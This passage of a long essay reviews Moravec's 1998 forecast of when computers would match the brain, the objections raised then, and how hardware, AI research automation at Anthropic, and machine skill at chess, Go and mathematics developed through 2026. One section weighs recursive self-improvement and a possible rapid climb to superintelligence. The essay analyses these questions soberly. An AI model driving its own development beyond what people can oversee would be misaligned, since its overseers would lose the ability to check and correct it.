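| 12 months | 17.6 | about 2016 |
| 18 months | 26.4 | about 2024 |
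| 24 months | 35.2 | about 2033 |

Moravec's own forecast for cheap machines was the 2020s, which allows for some slowing from the pace of 1998. He expected the industry to get around each physical limit as it had before, and switches based on quantum interference to gradually replace ordinary transistors.

### The objections of 1998

In the first peer commentary on the paper, Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine progress in AI. If progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, a funder could speed it up by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the best machine anyone in AI has, Moravec needed to show that nobody in the field had more than 1 MIPS before 1990, but Hanson thought some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a supercomputer made of thousands of small processors.

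In 1992, Moravec ran a robot program on a computer with 4,096 processors. The program never got more than about 40 MIPS out of them, because they spent so much time passing data to one another, and the workstation on his desk already gave him 20. He then built a small model of the proposal to fire researchers and spend the savings on hardware. In the model, the price of computing halves every year, and 1,000 researchers, each costing $100,000 a year and using a computer that costs the same, achieve full AI in year 20. With 500 researchers, AI arrives in year 19. With 125 it arrives in year 17, and with ten, each running a $10 million supercomputer, in year 14.

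He didn't believe the last figure, because ten people couldn't do enough trial and error. Hanson answered that the model left out trial and error, and needed to include how many trials AI takes and how that number depends on people and machines. If a large workforce had no disadvantages, the best plan would be to stop all research until the day the hardware became cheap, then hire millions of people.

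Hanson's other objection was stronger. Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, fields that many AI researchers had avoided precisely because they seemed limited by computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and Moravec had no evidence about those problems. Narayanan later suspected the same kind of selection behind Moravec's paradox.

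Moravec conceded that intelligence needs "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" and that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but he maintained that computing power determined how fast machines improved under existing conditions. Language models suggest that both men were partly right. Programs did need the knowledge, as Hanson's researchers believed, but the researchers had expected to write it in by hand. Programs instead acquired it by training on huge amounts of text, which required far more computing power.

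Other commentators questioned the target. Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina, a flat and highly specialized tissue, could stand for the rest of the brain. He preferred to compare neuron counts, and the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small, though his ratio implies that it was too large. Sandberg's separate estimate, based on signals passing between groups of neurons in the cortex, was higher than Moravec's, at 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than neuron count, since evolution can build one large neuron as easily as two small ones. He admitted that the retina could mislead in either direction. It may be unusually efficient because vision is so important, or unusually inefficient because it has to be transparent.

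Paul Hughes argued that tiny structures inside each neuron also compute, which would raise the computing power needed to match the brain at least a hundredfold. Moravec had a good answer. He had measured what the retina accomplishes, so his estimate already included whatever goes on inside its cells.

The remaining objection was that speed isn't enough. Wlodzislaw Duch recalled Japan's fifth-generation computer project, which had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second and achieved little. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, also thought the missing part was software, but because he believed the hardware was already good enough. He guessed that reprogrammable chips at $20 each could reproduce Deep Blue's 256 chess processors for less than $6,000, on a machine that could also do other things. If so, the hardware for human-level AI already existed in 1998,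 and what remained was, he joked, "a small matter of programming". Moravec thought most of his colleagues still underrated scale. He argued that nobody expects a mouse to reason, though its brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, while early AI researchers had worked with a hundred-millionth of the necessary power.

### How the hardware forecast turned out

Whether home computers have reached 100 million MIPS depends on the kind of chip. AMD's Ryzen 9 3950X, an ordinary desktop processor that sold for $749 in 2019, ran at about 750,000 MIPS on a common benchmark. Speeds had doubled every two years from 500 MIPS in 1998, and at that rate general-purpose processors will reach 100 million MIPS in about 2033.

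Graphics chips reached this level sooner. Nvidia rates its GeForce RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, at about 105 trillion arithmetic operations per second. That price is about $1,000 in 1998 money, so on this reckoning Moravec's price forecast was almost exactly right. Graphics chips reach such speeds by performing the same simple operation on thousands of numbers at once, rather than through quantum interference. The Connection Machine worked in roughly the same way. Moravec's robot program couldn't use this method, but neural networks can because they consist almost entirely of such operations.

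The memory half of Moravec's forecast failed. He estimated that matching the human brain would take 100 million megabytes, but the Nvidia card has 32,000, about 3,000 times too few. His rule of one megabyte per MIPS does not hold for the chips that now run most AI.

The computing power needed to match the human brain remains uncertain. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several methods of estimating it, including Moravec's. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, given the right software, and put less than a 10 percent chance on needing more than 10²¹. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ is a little low by this standard. If computing power doubles every two years, a tenfold higher target delays the date by less than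 seven years, while a target of 10²¹ would delay it by almost half a century.

It is harder for Moravec to explain why suitable hardware existed for years without producing anything like a human mind. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 100 trillion operations per second in 2005. Moravec could reply that he had predicted this too, since he expected the owners of such machines to use them for physics, and they did. Even so, the delay shows that predicting when the hardware will arrive isn't enough to predict when AI will.

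In a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that matching the brain's use of a resource tells us almost nothing about when a machine will do what the brain does. Moravec was his first example of someone who had overlooked this. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody expected AI to appear when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. The amount of computing a task needs depends on the method, so it can't be known without knowing the method.

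The argument is a convincing objection to a precise date, but a weaker one to Moravec's broader claim that AI would remain poor until computers became vastly more powerful and would then improve quickly, which is more or less what happened.

Moravec underestimated how much people would spend. When the commentator David Villa asked why nobody should put $20 million into a human-level machine right away, Moravec answered that it would take hundreds of millions and that no one with money saw a reason to pay. He was happy to spend his time "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". Companies later ran the crash program he had ruled out, with budgets in the billions, so the water level now depends on the largest computers used for training rather than on the computer in a typical home.

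Moravec did foresee how those machines would be used. A program's learning can be copied, whereas an animal has to learn everything for itself, so he expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to process the training examples and copy the results into huge numbers of cheaper machines. Companies produce language models this way, although the computers that train a model are often much more than a thousand times as powerful as the one that answers a user's question. Copying also means that machines overtake people at a skill everywhere at nearly the same time, since a company that has trained one capable machine can give the same ability to all the others.

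Hardware is also only one of the inputs. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Erdil and colleagues, found that better methods halved the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Chips improved much more slowly. Even so, the study credited more of the overall improvement to larger training runs than to better methods. The amount of training data also matters. In 2022 DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla that was clearly better than its earlier model Gopher, using the same amount of computing but a network a quarter of the size and more than four times as much text.

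The inputs are hard to separate because researchers need computing power to discover better methods. Still, a change of method can alter the pace by itself. Epoch AI tracks the best score on its Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests, and found that growth sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Moravec's curve of MIPS per dollar would not have predicted this speedup.

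### Tegmark's tipping point

Villa gave a second argument for spending $20 million in 1998. If that sum would nearly buy human-level intelligence, then $30 million or $40 million might buy something better, which could improve its own design and eventually produce "very cheap, very powerful super-minds". Moravec discussed the cost but did not address the rest of the argument.

Tegmark's version of the landscape includes AI design as one of the skills, and the tipping point comes when the water covers it. Until then, the water rises because people improve machines, but afterwards machines can do this work themselves, perhaps much faster, and each improvement makes them better at making the next. Tegmark thought the sea might then quickly cover all the remaining land. The order of the remaining peaks would hardly matter, since a skill just above AI design and one far above it might go under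 within months of each other.

Designing AI involves writing code, running experiments, interpreting results, and choosing what to try next. These tasks lie at different heights, though the drawing suggests they occupy a single patch of ground. Machines can therefore speed up the work long before they can do all of it. Hanson expects no single critical level because he thinks machines will take over the many tasks of an economy gradually.

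### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how the companies divide their computing power.

The first measure is close to a map of Tegmark's patch. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, describes the method. Anthropic sampled work records, messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. It arranged them into a tree of 542 kinds of work, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The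 scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude at least collaborated with a person. It did none of the work fully autonomously, so in Tegmark's strict sense the water had not covered AI design.

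An obvious weakness of the method is that Claude was rating itself. The index also can't show how much faster the work goes, because a person who supervises a task may spend nearly as long checking it as they would have spent doing it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90 percent or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Lines of code are easy to count, but they measure quantity rather than quality, so they are an imperfect guide to progress.

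Line counts may still be informative. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published a calculation by its researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) of what eight times as much code would imply if each line were as good as before. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, but under every standard economic model he tried, total output per researcher had more than doubled. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and Anthropic itself warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain.

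Staff surveys don't settle how much AI speeds up research. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey was of little use as evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

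An experiment would be better, but experiments have become hard to run. METR (2026) tried to time software developers working with and without AI, but many now refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it. Those who remained were probably the ones AI helps least, which would make the measured speedup too small. Developers running several AI agents at once also couldn't reliably say how long any one task had taken.

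Tests of particular research skills show a large difference between carrying out an experiment and deciding which one to run. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on making a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. This is the most mechanical kind of work, because the goal and the scoring are fixed in advance.

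Claude had more freedom in an AI safety project that aimed to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers, working for about a week, closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution didn't transfer well to full-sized models.

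Anthropic also looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had gone in an unhelpful direction. It asked its models what they would have done next, and a Claude judge that could see how each session ended compared their answers with the person's choice. The judge rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 percent of the time, against 51 percent for the best model of five months earlier. But these were all moments when the person was known to have chosen badly. In 127 others, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time, so machines still don't seem to have overtaken people at judging what to try next.

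### Has progress sped up?

None of this shows directly that AI is improving faster. The best attempt to find out is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data that included the scores of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main results. METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised METR.

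The estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are.

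METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. The guess about AI's share deserves more caution than the doubling itself, because progress had already sped up by nearly as much in April 2024, when AI was doing very little research. New training methods seem to have caused that earlier speedup.

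Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that most of the evidence it found most informative had been redacted. The trend looks like a lasting acceleration only when the scores of unreleased internal models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

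Whether the multiple is 1.4 or 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) summarizes this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automation. In the filing for its planned stock market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already passed its early warning threshold.

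### Whether the acceleration will compound

Speeding up researchers doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI help doesn't by itself give a company more chips or data, and that researchers find the easiest ideas first. If the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time. For the pace of progress to double, AI must speed up the human part of the work by much more than a factor of two.

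Anthropic describes the same limit as Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Making 80 percent of the work ten times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 3.6, and no improvement to that 80 percent can push the factor past 5. Anthropic has already run into this limit. Once Claude was writing most of the code, people couldn't review it fast enough, and employees now have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

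Estimates differ on how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts both that estimate and the fourfold gain. It guesses that progress doubles when researchers work about five times as fast, while a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests about eight times.

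If researchers working five times as fast would double the pace of progress, then under Amdahl's law the human part must make up 62.5 percent of the job, and researchers working 40 times as fast would raise the pace only to 2.6 times the original. But faster researchers may be able to compensate for scarce computing by choosing their experiments more carefully. A simple way to allow for this is to let the pace grow as a power of researchers' speed, which makes progress almost five times as fast at 40-fold speed. The two formulas differ only beyond fivefold speed, where there are no data. Redwood expects 40-fold speed to do "much more" than double the pace, which fits the second formula better.

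Compounding also raises the question of whether each gain makes the next one come sooner. If the pace of progress doubles whenever models gain as much as they used to gain in a year, the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, and the next three, and the pace exceeds any limit before two years are up. If each doubling instead requires twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes a year, which is fast but steady. If each requires three times as much, the doublings take 1 year, then 1.5, then 2.25, and the acceleration gradually fades.

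Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a similar projection by Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's automation index and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But METR has measured only about one doubling, which is compatible with all three of the imaginary cases. Past expert forecasts don't help much either, since recent ones have been too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had studied the question closely, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

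Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall but lists possible causes. More data and computing might not produce good research judgment, or the world might run short of chips and electricity. If AI did take over all of the research, the company expects that the pace would again depend on computing power, as in Moravec's account, and on how quickly AI found more efficient ways to use it. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

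## Calculation, games, proof and programming

Machines now outperform the best people at all the skills Moravec placed in the lower half of his landscape (arithmetic, rote memorization, chess and theorem proving), but theorem proving took almost thirty years longer than he expected.

### Calculation

Moravec estimated that by the start of the Second World War, calculating machines had made sums a thousand times faster than working by hand. That figure overstates the machines' advantage in ordinary offices. In a contest in Tokyo in November 1946, the abacus champion Kiyoshi Matsuzaki beat an American soldier using an electric calculator in four rounds out of five, losing only at multiplication.

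In February 1946 the US Army unveiled ENIAC, an electronic computer that could work out the path of an artillery shell in 30 seconds. A person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours, or 2,400 times as long. But NASA still employed people to calculate in 1962, when the astronaut John Glenn asked for the mathematician Katherine Johnson to check the computer's figures for his orbit.

Record clerks fit Moravec's metaphor less well. In it, the flood began driving them out in the late 1940s, but the number of clerical workers in the United States kept rising for decades. Keeping records also meant reading handwriting, chasing missing forms and answering the telephone, which computers could not do.

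### Checkers and chess

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program in the 1950s that improved by adjusting how it scored positions. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom Moravec calls the Connecticut champion. But in 1966 Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were contesting the world title, each played it four times and won every game.

Moravec wrote that Chinook, a checkers program by Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta, had "consistently bested" the human champion since 1994, but the matches were closer than that suggests. Marion Tinsley, who had lost only a handful of games in forty years, beat Chinook in 1992. In their 1994 rematch, Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six draws, and Chinook took the title. It then drew a match with the next-best player, Don Lafferty, and won another by a single game, with 31 draws. In 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that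 perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, so a program that uses their result can't lose.

Chess offers a more detailed record, because the Elo system rates people and programs on the same scale. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points, with a draw counting as half. A player with a 100-point lead should therefore score 64 percent, and one with a 400-point lead 91 percent. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI, puts a beginner at about 800, the average player at 1500 and professionals at 2200. The highest human rating it lists is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014.

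Moravec's chart of computer chess starts near 800 in 1956, around the time of a program by Alex Bernstein of IBM that Moravec says "played atrociously". AI Impacts could not find where Moravec got this rating, so the beginning of the climb is uncertain. The end is easier to document. In February 1996 Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, but he won three of the other five and drew two. In May 1997 Kasparov lost a match for the first time, when an improved version won their second match with two wins, one loss and three draws.

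A single game decided that match, which isn't enough to show that Deep Blue was the stronger player. Rating lists put the crossing later. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902, 51 points above the highest human rating so far, Kasparov's 2851. That lead corresponds to an expected score of 57 percent. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* dates the crossing to 2005, with the program Shredder 9. Both dates come from a Swedish list of programs running on ordinary computers, so part of the delay after 1997 is the time it took such computers to reach Deep Blue's strength. The programs' ratings also come mostly from games against one another, so the comparison with people is approximate.

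Chess programs' ratings rose from 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, an average of 43 points a year. At a steady pace, programs would have passed the average player in about 1973 and reached professional level in about 1990. In 1984 the best machine on the Swedish list, the Novag Super Constellation, had a rating of 1631, so shoppers could buy a machine slightly better than the average player thirteen years before Deep Blue's victory. Chess therefore covers a range of heights in the landscape, and the date when machines overtook humans can differ by more than thirty years depending on which players are meant.

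Moravec attributed the climb to a few good ideas, better scoring, a growing store of openings and endings, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that programs could examine. If speed alone had caused the climb, each tenfold increase would have added about 270 points. This explains why computer chess improved so gradually while computers became millions of times faster.

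Chess programs kept improving after they surpassed every human player. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, and Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about 2 percent of the points against it.

### Go and the width of the human range

Machines took longer to overtake humans at Go, which Moravec didn't label on his landscape, than at chess. A Go player has roughly 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess. Deep Blue looked an average of fourteen half-moves ahead, and at that depth Go has about a trillion times as many possible sequences as chess. It is also hard to write a rule for judging who is winning at Go, because the stones, unlike chess pieces, have no fixed values to add up.

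DeepMind's AlphaGo handled both problems by learning. Its neural networks trained first on games by strong players and then on games AlphaGo played against itself, until they could suggest a few promising moves and estimate who was ahead. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, by four games to one.

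AI Impacts has collected data on how long AI took to cross the range of human performance in several skills. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

| Skill | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 years |
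| Go | beginner, by 1987 | superhuman, 2017 | over 30 years |
| Naming objects in photographs (ImageNet) | untrained person | trained person | 3 years |

The last row, from AI Impacts (2020), measures something slightly different. An untrained adult already has a lifetime of practice at seeing, and training mostly adds the ability to tell apart things like dog breeds. The range between untrained and trained people is therefore narrow, and a machine can cross it quickly once it reaches the bottom. Erdil's theory would predict this difference. People vary enormously at chess, which evolution never optimized them for, so machines could enter the human range early and still take decades to get through it. Machines took much longer to reach the bottom of the human range in object recognition, but very little time to go from there to the top.

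### What EQP proved

Moravec's evidence that the flood had reached theorem proving was the work of one program on one problem. The problem went back to 1933, when Edward Huntington published a short set of equations for Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Soon afterwards Herbert Robbins proposed a simpler set. Writing *x* + *y* for "*x* or *y*" and *n*(*x*) for "not *x*", it consists of two rules allowing the terms of a sum to be reordered and regrouped, plus one equation:

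*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*

The equation holds in ordinary logic. Robbins asked whether all the other laws of Boolean algebra follow from these three, and the problem stayed open until EQP solved it.

People had already done much of the work. According to McCune's *Robbins Algebra Lemmas*, Steve Winker proved in the early 1980s that the answer is yes if there are always two elements *C* and *D* for which *n*(*C* + *D*) = *n*(*C*). In ordinary logic, such a pair is easy to find, because *D* can be a statement that is always false. It is harder to prove from Robbins's three rules alone that such a pair must exist.

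William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory wrote EQP to search for proofs of this kind. The program substitutes one known equation into another, simplifies the result, and adds it to its stock. It avoids much repetition by treating sums that differ only in the order of their terms as the same. Eventually it derived an equation of the form Winker needed. McCune (1996) announced in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* that the program had found the proof automatically. Veroff (2002) writes in *Robbins Algebra* that the proof established conditions that earlier researchers had shown to be enough.

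By one standard EQP had beaten the world's best mathematicians, since none of them had found the proof. But the problem suited it unusually well, because there were three short rules to start from and a single equation to reach. A mathematics student could prove hundreds of theorems that nobody could have stated in a form EQP could use.

Faster computers alone would not have taken this method much further. If each step of a proof had only ten reasonable choices, there would be 10¹⁵ possible proofs of 15 steps and 10¹⁰⁰ of 100 steps. Mathematicians get through long proofs by inventing intermediate claims and judging which ones are worth trying, and nobody knew how to program either skill. Most research also relies on thousands of earlier definitions and theorems, which somebody would have had to type in as exact formulas.

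Language models got around this because they could learn from mathematics as people had written it. They were bad at it at first, and djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that only a few years earlier people mocked them for being unable to multiply reliably. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each scored 35 points out of 42, while five of the high school students competing got full marks. Olympiad problems have known answers, so it wasn't obvious that the skill would carry over to research. But Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians who began experimenting with the models were soon finding and proving in a day new results that would once have taken weeks or months.

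### The proofs of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about points on a flat surface. Erdős thought that, in any arrangement, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows distinctly faster than he predicted. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result up to then.

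OpenAI followed in the summer with ten results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, and each cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many problems it had spent that much on without success. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that for its next release, on October 6, OpenAI tried about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9 percent. It had solved 63 percent of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27 percent. The average cost was very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

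The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which a player colors many dots, and each rule connects two dots so that the color of one dictates the color of the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some coloring obeys nearly all the rules from puzzles in which every coloring breaks nearly all of them. The proof implies limits on approximate answers to other problems. For example, a method from the 1990s can divide any network into two groups with at least 87.8 percent of the maximum possible number of links between them. The proof means that guaranteeing a higher percentage is as hard as solving the problem exactly.

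Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) includes the reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help and compared it to something written on psychedelics. But she recognized a completely new construction in it and concluded there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens". Kasparov had used nearly the same word for Deep Blue. Moravec expected more people to have this experience as machines reached their fields. Moshkovitz, however, was describing how strange the proof was, not arguing that its author had a mind.

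Some of the strangeness comes from unexpected combinations of familiar methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favorite tricks, which he had used in a couple of papers, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

The same release contained a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the spacing of the prime numbers to a function called zeta. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros of this function all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured that they lie exactly on the center line, at 1/2. Until 2026 mathematicians had ruled out only a sliver at the edges of the strip. OpenAI's model proved that the strip contains no zeros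 to the right of 7/8 and therefore, by symmetry, none to the left of 1/8. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through this proof, unlike other recent ones.

Six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The full hypothesis puts a much tighter limit than the October result on the error in the formula that estimates how many primes lie below a given number. There are roughly 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰. Ignoring smaller factors, the October result limits the error in that estimate to about 10³⁵, while the full hypothesis limits it to about 10²⁰.

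Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), which appeared the next day, explains how volunteers confirmed it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got identical output. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, not an easier one with the same name. Several independent programs then checked the reasoning, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false argument.

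People played a larger part in this proof than in most of OpenAI's October results. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is better evidence of what a mathematician can do with a machine than of what a machine can do alone. Three days later Anthropic released a proof of another old problem, which Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, describes as a warm-up for P versus NP. P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can always find an answer quickly if it can check one quickly, was still open in early December.

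### How much of mathematics has gone under

djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved, because famous examples alone could mislead. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes figures from the same analysis for the top 300. Of the 95 solutions in 2026, AI systems or people working with them produced 88, and people alone produced seven.

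An older estimate gives some idea of how unusual this is. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after being proposed. At that rate, about 21 problems on a list of 100 should be resolved in 34 years, at first one every seventeen months.

The size of the jump depends on the list. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems and found about three solutions a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. This is about a fourfold increase, far smaller than in djbinder's count. In both counts, machines had a part in nearly all of the major solutions in 2026.

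Only a minority of the AI results were counterexamples, which can be found by searching until one turns up. They made up a fifth of the AI results in djbinder's top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found that 21 percent of the results in OpenAI's October release were counterexamples.

Machines are now better at finding proofs than the best mathematicians, and each result costs less than a mathematician's weekly wages. Like people, they still fail at most of the problems they try. They are worse at explaining proofs than at finding them. Alpöge estimates that a readable version of the Riemann proof would run to more than 250,000 pages. Pagel notes that nobody has read the 17 million lines, which probably contain undiscovered connections between branches of mathematics. Mathematicians usually want a proof in order to understand why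 something is true, and the machines have often found proofs without providing that understanding.

Machines also crossed the human range in mathematics quickly. Leech and colleagues point out that five years earlier every AI system struggled with simple grade-school word problems. If that marks the bottom of the human range, the crossing took about a tenth of the time it took in chess.

### Writing and programming

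Moravec put neither writing nor programming on his map. It is hard to say when machines overtake people at writing, because the result depends on who is judging. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed 1,634 people poems by ten famous poets alongside imitations by a version of ChatGPT. The readers correctly told whether a poem was by a human or a machine 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Most of them knew little about poetry, and simple poems can be easier to like than great ones.

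Expert readers were more demanding in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked trained writers and AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. The experts strongly preferred the human passages when the models worked only from instructions and examples. When the researchers gave ChatGPT further training on an author's complete works, the experts preferred its passages. So machines can match good writers over a page, at least in imitation. Neither study tested whether they can sustain that quality over a novel or have something worth writing about.

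Programming has clearer tests. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode finished near the middle of the field in simulated entries to ten online programming contests. Less than four years later, in September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best human team solved 11.

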